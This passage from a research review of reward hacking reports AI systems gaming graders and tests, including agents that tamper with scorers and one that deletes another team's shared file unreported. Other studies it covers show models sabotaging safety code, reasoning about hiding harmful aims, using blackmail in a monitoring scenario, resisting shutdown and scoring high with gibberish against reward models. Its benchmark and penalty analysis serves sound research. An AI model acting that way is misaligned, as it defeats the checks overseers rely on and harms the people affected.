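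The gap is too large to be chance, and a general difference in skill is unlikely to explain it, because R1-Zero completed only slightly more tasks than V3. But Thaman points out that the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning. R1-Zero may cheat more because reinforcement learning rewarded exploits, or because it never had the fine-tuning that taught V3 how an assistant normally behaves.

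R1-Zero also had the higher rate in all four families of tasks, but the published rates seem too precise for the sample size. Each family has ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit in those 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7%, yet the published rates for V3 run from 0.4% to 0.8%.

At every developer, Thaman finds higher rates in models trained mainly for reasoning through reinforcement learning. At OpenAI, for example, the rate rises from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. However, sorting the models involves some judgement. Thaman classes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the more reasoning-oriented model and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the one with broader safety training, although the two also differ in many other ways.

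### Benchmarks that point in different directions

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then combine the same features, as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

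This result is weaker evidence about exploitation than it seems. When every model passes almost all the visible tests, the gap between visible and hidden results is roughly the share of hidden tests that a model fails. A model that programs better will fail fewer of them, even if it is just as likely to cheat. A gap also appears without any cheating when a program's features work separately but not together.

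ImpossibleBench, published in October 2025 by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, uses tests that a model can pass only by cheating, so differences in programming skill do not affect the comparison. According to Rogero's summary of the results, more capable models generally cheated more, except for Claude models. The benchmark cannot distinguish a model that is good at finding ways past the tests from one that is merely willing to use an obvious one. Its conditions are also extreme, and the models that Roth and colleagues tested hacked far less on EvilGenie, where honest solutions exist.

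Rogero also cites an analysis by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, which found that more capable models cheated more, except in OpenAI's GPT family. In the other comparison, Anthropic's models were the exception. These exceptions suggest that capability alone doesn't determine cheating rates, especially since a different developer's whole range breaks the pattern on each benchmark.

### Rates in late 2026

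The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker has current figures for 20 models, and its reward hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

The scenarios in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) cover 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

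| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Four models with openly available weights ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. The intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example), so the order of neighbouring models means little. But chance cannot explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

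Some of the strongest available models have the lowest cheating rates here, so more capable models do not always cheat more. These results don't show that capability reduces cheating, because the models come from developers with different training methods and Gray Swan did not vary one factor at a time. The storage example also required no skill to find an exploit, since deleting a large file is an obvious way to free up space. A benchmark full of such cases would mostly measure whether a model stays within limits that nobody enforces.

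The two OpenAI results at the top contrast with that of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Rogero, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same set of software tasks. The tasks behind the two findings differ too much to calculate a drop in cheating from one model to the next, but a developer's position in one ranking is evidently a poor guide to its position in another a few months later.

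These measurements also define cheating differently. In its cybersecurity tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules forbid. AISI uses a language model to look for such actions and treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some. If more capable models use exploits that are harder to recognise, the results would understate how much they cheat compared with weaker models.

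### Studies that vary one cause

#### Ability

Pan and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of ability, because they changed a policy's size or precision in simulated environments while keeping the proxy the same. Some experiments with language models instead give the model the exploit, as Khalifa and colleagues did through contaminated fine-tuning data.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, in which the agents could see a shared record of earlier submissions. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

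An agent that saw the cheat learned both how to do it and that it would work, so this result alone can't separate ability from inclination. Vaid separated the two by changing only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labeled "accepted", and most still did when it was labeled "rejected". Knowing the method therefore seems to account for much of the increase, although an example might also make cheating look normal regardless of its label.

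The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A model working alone may therefore cheat rarely because it hasn't thought of an exploit, and seeing one example may be enough to change that.

#### Task difficulty

Thaman's benchmark tests each model on a standard and a harder version of every task. The harder versions have two to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, misleading extra files and more hidden checks, but the same available exploits. The median successful honest run took 23 commands or other tool calls on the harder versions, up from 12 on the standard ones. All 13 models had a higher exploit rate on the harder versions, including the two Claude models that had never used an exploit on the standard ones. The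 increases for those two are within the margin of error, so the evidence that difficulty raises the exploit rate comes from the consistent increase across models.

Thaman attributes the increase to models turning to exploits when honest work becomes much more complicated than the shortcut. Longer runs could also account for part of it, because they give a model more chances to come across an exploit. If every tool call had the same small chance of leading to an exploit, going from 12 calls to 23 would raise the rate from 11.8% to about 21% for o3 and from 6.8% to about 13% for o1. The measured rates were 19.6% and 12.4%. Run length could therefore explain the whole rise for the models that exploit most, but not for GPT-4o, whose rate rose to 4.1% when the same assumption predicts only 1.7%.

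Thaman also linked tasks into chains where each step needs the previous step's output. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. If the risk per step were constant, the rate would climb steadily. The fifth step is the first whose result the model cannot check, because the grader uses hidden data. Thaman suggests that this uncertainty makes shortcuts more attractive.

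The training experiments by Wu and Tang and by Wong and colleagues agree with these results. Their models hacked less, or later, when the problems were easier. A given task is easier for a more capable model, so its exploit rate on a fixed set of tasks may fall simply because it can solve more of them honestly. Developers tend to give stronger models harder tasks, which would offset some of that drop.

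#### Inclination

Instructions can change how often a model cheats without changing its skills. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises under three prompts, 1,518 runs in total. In each exercise, the model had to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The first prompt did not mention cheating, the second told the model to solve the exercise legitimately, and the third listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs under the first prompt and 8.5% under the third.

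About three quarters of the cheating under the first prompt therefore came from what the models were inclined to do without a rule. Four models, however, cheated more under a stricter prompt, and some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web for solutions to probing the test system. Roth and colleagues also found a large drop when they explicitly banned access to their planted files. But Rogero reports that in a test METR published in 2025, the cheating rate was still 80% after a request not to cheat, and 95% after a request to use only methods the designer had probably intended.

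In the same study, capability is hard to compare because cheating raised the models' pass rates. Under the first prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. Ranking the models by pass rate would therefore make the better ones appear to cheat more, partly because cheating had raised their scores.

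*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, examines whether training produces reward-seeking, which prompts can't show because they reveal only how far an existing inclination shifts. As Rogero describes it, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research fine-tuned versions of o3 to hold beliefs about what users and developers want and about what the grading program rewards, then observed which the model followed when the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader rewards, and did so more as training progressed.

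The model already believes it knows what the grader rewards, so it does not need to search for an exploit. Its growing preference for the grader is therefore hard to explain by a growing ability to find flaws. The result covers a single model, and beliefs that researchers implant by fine-tuning may not work like beliefs a model forms during a task. The experiment also measures what the model chooses when the grader and user conflict, rather than how much task performance falls in ordinary training.

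#### Safety training

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of safety training. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share a base model but differ in all the training that followed. In Gray Swan's figures, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, but a new version of a model differs in skills as well as safety training, and either could explain the drop.

A clean test would compare saved versions of one model from just before and just after its safety training, on the same tasks and with exploits that take no skill to find. It would also need tasks of more than one difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had exploit rates of zero on Thaman's standard tasks, so results on those tasks could not have shown further improvement in either model or a difference between them.

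## Training a policy to exploit the proxy on purpose

Researchers sometimes deliberately train a policy to exploit a proxy. Some do this to find flaws in a reward model and repair them before a policy exploits them in ordinary training. Others do it to study how a policy that has learned to exploit one proxy behaves on other tasks.

### Finding flaws in a reward model

Adv-RM, a method that Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trains a policy called the attacker to produce bad outputs that a reward model scores highly. It uses two reward models, the target and another that serves as a cross-check. Let R₁ be the target's score and R₂ the cross-check's, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the target scores an output above the base policy's average for that prompt, the attacker earns

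R₁ − λR₂,

where λ was between 8 and 12 in the experiments. Otherwise, the attacker receives a large penalty.

Suppose λ is 10 and the base policy's average target score is 0. An output that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the cross-check receives a reward of 21. An output that scores 3 on the target and 2 on the cross-check receives −17, despite its higher target score. The attacker therefore learns to produce outputs with above-average target scores and very low cross-check scores.

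Disagreement between reward models can indicate low quality because the models tend to disagree about responses unlike those in their training data. Such responses are probably poor, since they also differ from the competent answers in that data. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and two smaller models trained on its preferences. Disagreement had almost no correlation with gold reward among the base policy's responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's outputs, where disagreement was much larger.

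Rewarding the attacker only for disagreement between the two reward models was not enough. Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target scored the output above average while the output's gold reward was about two standard deviations below average. Weighting the two reward models equally cut the success rate from 93% to 16%. Two models can also disagree about how good a good answer is, so the attacker apparently needs a strong incentive to produce outputs that the cross-check scores very low.

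The method also worked on three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse response in 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacks respectively. Some of the highly scored outputs only repeated the prompt, and others had no punctuation. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) got leading reward models to give high scores to meaningless text.

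### Repairing the reward model

To repair the target reward model, Bukharin and colleagues kept the attacker's outputs that it scored above average despite unusually large disagreement. They paired each output with an ordinary response from the base policy and labelled the latter as preferred, so the new pairs needed no human ratings. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and then trained an attacker against it. After two rounds, the attacks no longer succeeded. Adding more pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacker's outputs were too similar.

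When Bukharin and colleagues then trained ordinary policies on the repaired reward model, quality took two to three times as many training steps to start falling. Peak quality improved only slightly in the experiment with a gold reward model. The repair therefore mostly delays overoptimisation, and a developer who could stop conventional training at peak quality would gain little from it. The repair also triples the total compute used, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

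The repair would have been hard to detect with a standard accuracy test. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses first, the score rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained on adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the base policy than policies trained on ordinary reward models. An AI judge compared responses from one of the policies trained on an adversarially trained reward model with the base policy's, preferring the trained policy's in 57.7% of comparisons and the base policy's in 37.3%. These figures compare the policy only with the base policy, so they do not show an advantage over using an ordinary reward model.

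### When the reward models share an error

Adv-RM can miss a flaw that both reward models have. If both overrate flattery, a flattering answer might score 2 on each, which gives the attacker a reward of −18 when λ is 10. Training then steers the attacker away from flattery, so no flattering answers enter the repair data. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It is serious when both models learn from the same comparisons, since they are then likely to pick up the same biases.

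*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method and compares it with Adv-RM. The method trains one policy to exploit a reward model and trains an auditor to recognise the exploits. The auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activity as input. During later training, it reduces the reward for suspicious responses. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

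| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Conventional reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the exploiting policy's outputs | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor reduces suspicious rewards | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM prevented about 60% of the rise in sycophancy and 39% of the rise in gaming. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining increases to biases that Adv-RM's two reward models share. The figures fit that explanation, but testing it would require reward models trained on independent data.

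The cross-check can also be wrong when the target is right. Adv-RM then labels a good output as the worse one, which introduces an error into the new reward model. Human judges did not confirm 17% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, so such mistakes may not be rare.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that training a policy and a reward model against each other at the same time can be unstable, because the reward keeps changing while the policy learns. Adv-RM avoids some of this instability by finishing each attack before training the next reward model.

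### Teaching exploitation by example

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) studies what else a policy learns when it learns to exploit evaluations. The training data are over a thousand short conversations about harmless tasks, such as writing poems or simple functions. In each, the user sets a task and explains how the answer will be evaluated, and the assistant exploits that evaluation instead of doing the task well.

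After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, models also exploited the scoring of new tasks, including more realistic ones. Given a choice of graders, they preferred less knowledgeable ones. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring, such as fantasising about a dictatorship and trying to avoid being shut down. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training.

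In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data. They then asked it eight open-ended questions 100 times each and had an AI judge rate the answers. Some of the answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on a control set of very similar conversations without exploits did not have this effect. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B also became misaligned, but less so.

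The control rules out fine-tuning in general as the cause of the emergent misalignment, but the effect is not specific to reward hacking. Tan and colleagues also produced it with examples of an assistant expressing unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Examples of popular tastes did not produce it. Part of what a model learns from *School of Reward Hacks* may therefore be to depart more generally from how an assistant normally behaves.

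A model might also treat a description of the scoring as an instruction to maximise the score. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* guards against this by making clear in every scenario that the exploit is unethical and forbidden. Its scenarios cover five levels of harm, so the researchers could train models on minor exploits and test them on more harmful ones.

### Reinforcing exploits in coding tasks

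In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model knowledge of some exploits, either by training it on invented documents that described them or by adding hints to its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding environments from Anthropic's model development in which those exploits worked.

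The policy learned to use the exploits, and its behaviour got worse on tests unrelated to the training tasks. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its responses to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful aims behind a cooperative answer. It also cooperated with malicious users. Further safety training on chat-style prompts corrected its behaviour in chats, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

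In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar spread in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and put hints about the exploits in its prompt. Their misalignment score averages ten measures: eight from scenarios run by an automated auditor, one from a scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and one from a scenario where it could frame a colleague for misconduct. The score rose as the model began to hack, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. Runs with the exploits closed off ended with lower scores.

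How the model learned about the exploits also affected its final score. Five runs that used only hints ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. In four other runs, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and these runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55. The model misbehaved more in these runs even though the documents had made it describe hacking more favourably. The documents also increased misbehaviour on the blackmail test before any reinforcement learning, so reinforcing the exploits did not account for all of the final score.

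In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the Anthropic experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models. With hints, all four learned to hack under most training settings, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent across models. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, hardly changed.

An average across tests can make misalignment look more widespread than it is. One of the most misaligned models, a version of Olmo-7B trained on documents, misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests. In one of those tests, it framed a colleague in 65% of trials, which accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 percentage points.

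Exploitation can also spread from one kind of proxy to another. When Beigi and colleagues trained a policy to game code tests, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it earned no reward for sycophancy. Training for sycophancy raised the rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

### What happens to ordinary ability

These experiments provide less evidence about lost skill than about misbehaviour. The tests in the environment that Jose and Stastny used are wrong, so the pass rate cannot show whether the model still programs well. Tan and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models two standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, GPQA and MMLU. Scores did not differ significantly between models fine-tuned with and without a system prompt designed to limit the spread of misbehaviour. This comparison shows that the prompt did little damage, but it does not show how much the fine-tuning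 itself lowered the scores.

Exploitation and real skill can increase together. Under the conventional reward model in the table above, the share of held-out programming problems solved on the first attempt rose from 31.6% to 37.1%, while gaming rose to 56.9%. But Beigi and colleagues also write that true performance in this setting collapsed below its starting level. The two results are hard to reconcile unless they come from different measures or stages of training.

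### Deliberate and unprompted exploiters

A policy trained to attack a reward model finds much worse failures than ordinary training does. Bukharin and colleagues also trained a policy only to raise the reward model's score, for three times as many steps as it took to reach the best performance. Its outputs counted as successful attacks only 1% to 3% of the time, compared with more than 90% for the attacking policy. Many were good answers with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting. The repaired reward model still delayed the decline in ordinary training, so training a reward model on extreme failures seems to help against milder ones too.

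*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, is the closest test of whether unprompted exploitation leads to wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of exploitable coding environments, without hints or documents about the exploits. Both models discovered exploits and attempted them in new environments, including a chess task. But they showed almost no wider misbehaviour on the six tests from the Anthropic experiment. The one exception was Kimi K2.5, which sometimes failed the test involving a monitoring system, as it had before training.

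Both models did show emergent misalignment, becoming broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on examples of insecure code. One explanation is that examples and documents present exploitation as a single trait that the model associates with bad character, while a policy that finds its own exploits learns separate tricks. Yudelson and Ivanov consider this possible but also suggest that their training may have been too short or too focused on software.

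GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed in the experiments by Golechha and colleagues either, even though its prompt there described the exploits. Its good behaviour without hints is therefore weak evidence that hints cause the spread.

In the number puzzles of Countdown-Code, the policy that Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned on contaminated examples copied the exploit in those examples. Another policy, trained with reinforcement learning alone, found a different exploit. The fine-tuned policy had a final hack rate of 96%, compared with 61% for the other, but it also had more than twice as many parameters, so the difference may be due to size.

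Even the policy that copied its exploit learned to hack in another way. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, an AI monitor classed 38% of the policy's passing solutions as hacks, up from 3% before any training on the puzzles. These solutions contained answers copied from the visible tests, whereas in the puzzles the policy had tampered with the tests. Khalifa and colleagues did not test for sabotage or deception, so their results show that reward hacking spread but not whether wider misbehaviour did.

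## Limiting how far the policy may move

Designers choose and check a proxy with ordinary behaviour in mind, so it usually tracks the goal well when behaviour is ordinary. For example, average speed is a sensible measure of traffic flow while drivers behave normally, and it misleads only when cars stop on the on-ramp. One way to limit reward hacking is therefore to keep the policy close to the base policy, for example with a KL penalty, because the proxy is more reliable there.

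### How far the gap can grow

Wahi sets out a simple bound on what such a limit achieves. Let the proxy's error on an output be its proxy reward minus its true reward, and suppose that all errors lie in an interval of width M. If the policy is d nats of KL divergence from the base policy, the proxy gap has changed by at most

M × √(d/2).

The bound holds because moving a share of the probability from some outputs to others changes the average error by at most M times that share, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the share to √(d/2).

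For example, if errors range from −0.2 to 0.3, M is 0.5. At a divergence of 0.08 nats, the gap between proxy and true reward can have grown by at most 0.5 × √(0.08/2), or 0.10. If proxy reward has risen by 0.15, true reward must have risen by at least 0.05. But if proxy reward has risen by only 0.06, true reward may have fallen by up to 0.04.

The bound is useless for moves of 2 nats or more, where it is at least M, the largest change the errors allow. It can also be loose for smaller moves. In the five-output example, best-of-8 under proxy A moves the policy by 1.11 nats. The errors span 1.0, so the bound allows the gap to grow by 0.75, but the gap grows by only 0.10.

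Keeping a policy closer to the base policy does not always make it exploit the proxy less. Wahi gives a counterexample with three worthless outputs that are equally likely under the base policy. The proxy wrongly gives the second output a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the proxy gap equals the probability that the trained policy produces the second output.

| Policy | Output probabilities | KL divergence | Proxy gap |
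|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Far | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Near | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

A set containing the base and near policies stays much closer to the base policy than a set containing the base and far policies, but its maximum gap is larger (0.40 against 0.33). The near policy moved towards the overrated output, while the far policy moved away from it.

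Every policy within a KL limit of 0.1 nats is also within a limit of 0.2 nats, so tightening the limit can only shrink the largest available gap or leave it unchanged. But the limit does not control the direction in which the policy moves.

### Correlation under the base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a different bound, based on how well the proxy tracks the true reward. They count a reward function as a proxy only if its correlation r with the true reward is positive across the states and actions the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

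In the five-output example, the correlation with true reward under the base policy is 0.93 for proxy A and −0.43 for proxy B, so only proxy A meets the definition. Best-of-100 under proxy A counts as reward hacking because true reward ends at 0.29, below the base policy's 0.31. Best-of-32 does not count, although true reward has already fallen from 0.68 to 0.49.

The definition yields a guarantee:

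gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often the new and base policies take each action in each state. It is the average of (new frequency / base frequency) − 1, weighted by the new frequencies.

The bound works by splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that does not. In these units, the remainder has variance 1 − r². A policy can raise the proxy by more often visiting states and actions where the remainder is large, and χ² limits how much it can gain that way.

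Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25. The subtracted term is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If the proxy has risen by 0.4 standard deviations, true reward has risen by at least 0.125. If the proxy has risen by 0.3 or less, the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

A proxy that correlates weakly with the true reward guarantees very little. At a given χ², the proxy can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. The bound guarantees a true gain only if the proxy's rise exceeds 60% of that maximum when the correlation r is 0.8, or 95% when r is 0.3.

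Laidlaw and colleagues based a training method on the bound, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), which subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. The exact visit frequencies are unknown in large environments, so ORPO trains a second network to classify which of the two policies a visit came from, and uses its output to estimate the ratio of those frequencies.

### Visited states instead of action probabilities

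The usual KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state. In a long task, small changes in these probabilities can add up to a very different outcome. Suppose a policy leaves a safe state with probability 0.001 at each step, and training raises this to 0.002. The KL divergence in that state is under 0.0004 nats per step, but the chance that the policy leaves within 1,000 steps rises from 63% to 86%.

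In the glucose simulation, too, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the base policy has similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad family based on action probabilities can prevent such failures in every environment.

For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

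The argument for preferring χ² to KL is that it more heavily penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Suppose training raises the probability of an output from 0.00001 to 0.01, a thousandfold increase. That output adds 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07, to the KL divergence and 0.01 × 999, or about 10, to χ².

#### Results

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations and on a language model. For the language model, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward and one with 8 billion supplied the gold reward. They also used a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes and can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

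The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher (or less negative) is better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on action probabilities | χ² on visited states and actions | Exact-reward control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
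| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained without a penalty ended up performing worse on the real task than its base policy. The χ² penalty on visits prevented this in all five settings. Policies trained with it achieved 84% of the control's improvement over the base policy in traffic and 86% in glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. The language model setting has no control because the researchers found that a policy could hack the larger reward model too.

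Measuring visits instead of action probabilities seems to matter more than replacing KL with χ². In the glucose simulation, a KL penalty on visits already reached −48.9. For the language model, the difference between χ² and KL (0.13) was smaller than the standard deviation across KL-penalised runs (0.27). In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on visited states alone performed best, at −10.24.

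These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, which a developer could not do. However, the χ² penalties on visits also worked over a wider range of strengths, so they depend less on that choice.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no distance

Kwa and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. They prove that some policies can then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very rarely produces an output that the proxy enormously overrates.

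Suppose the probability that the base policy's proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t³, for any t above 1. Outputs above t then have an average proxy reward of 1.5t. A policy can make these outputs more common and leave the rest in their original proportions:

| Cut-off t | Base probability above t | New probability | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
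| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | about 1,500 | 0.03 |

With a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 1, a rise of 15 would take at least 112.5 nats. The heavy tail allows the rise with less KL divergence because the errors grow faster than the divergence needed to reach them. If the true reward is light-tailed, the rare outputs with large errors can barely change its average, so the policy performs the task no better than the base policy.

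The bound in Wahi does not rule this out, because it applies only to errors within a finite range. As Kwa and colleagues point out, applying the KL penalty to visited states does not help either. A χ² limit does help if the proxy's variance is finite, as it is here, because the proxy can then rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. The policy in the second row has a χ² of about 100 million.

The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. A policy would essentially never sample an output with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so training could not reinforce it directly. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing under a fixed penalty. They are more concerned about a fixed KL budget, because a policy could keep raising its proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme while the quality of its other outputs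 declined.

#### Evidence from reward models

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested showed little sign of this problem. They scored ordinary responses with Starling 7B-alpha, and 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both Starling and a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, while Starling's were ambiguous because of an outlier.

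Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for text that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, and was extremely unlikely under the base policy. Producing it 1% of the time would move the policy about 13 nats from the base policy and raise the average score by only 0.019. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it cannot rule out a heavier tail.

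Light-tailed errors are not enough to make a KL penalty safe. The favourable result for proxy-score cut-offs also holds as a KL penalty is weakened, but both cases assume that errors are independent of true reward. Gao and colleagues measured a decline in gold reward with learned reward models, and found that a KL penalty did not increase gold reward at a given divergence. Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to errors that depend on quality.

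In one example, true reward follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of the average, where it has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero at every level of quality. But extremely high proxy scores almost always come from near-average outputs with large positive errors in their proxy scores, so selecting for such scores brings true reward back to the base policy's average.

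A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss if the cap made that loss count the same as a moderate one.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

ORPO trains on one proxy, although many possible true rewards have the same correlation with it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If both rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the worst possible true reward for a given policy is

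r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the earlier example, with r at 0.8, χ² at 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.4, this guarantees a true gain of 0.14, compared with 0.125 under the bound that ORPO uses. The new bound is never weaker, but both bounds are positive only when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²), so the new one doesn't guarantee improvement in any additional cases.

Liu and colleagues report much better worst-case rewards for their method than for ORPO. Measured in standard deviations, the worst-case reward improved from about −19,600 to −268 in traffic, from −5.3 million to −63 in the pandemic simulation, from −27.5 to −1.7 in glucose and from −1.84 to −0.10 for the language model. A large improvement was likely, since their method trains on worst-case reward and ORPO does not.

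All of these figures are still negative, while the base policy scores 0 on the same measure, so the bound did not guarantee an improvement over the base policy in any of the four settings.

The actual true rewards give a more mixed picture:

| Setting | Base policy | ORPO | ORPO with a better-trained second network | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
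| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | not applicable | 16.32 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |

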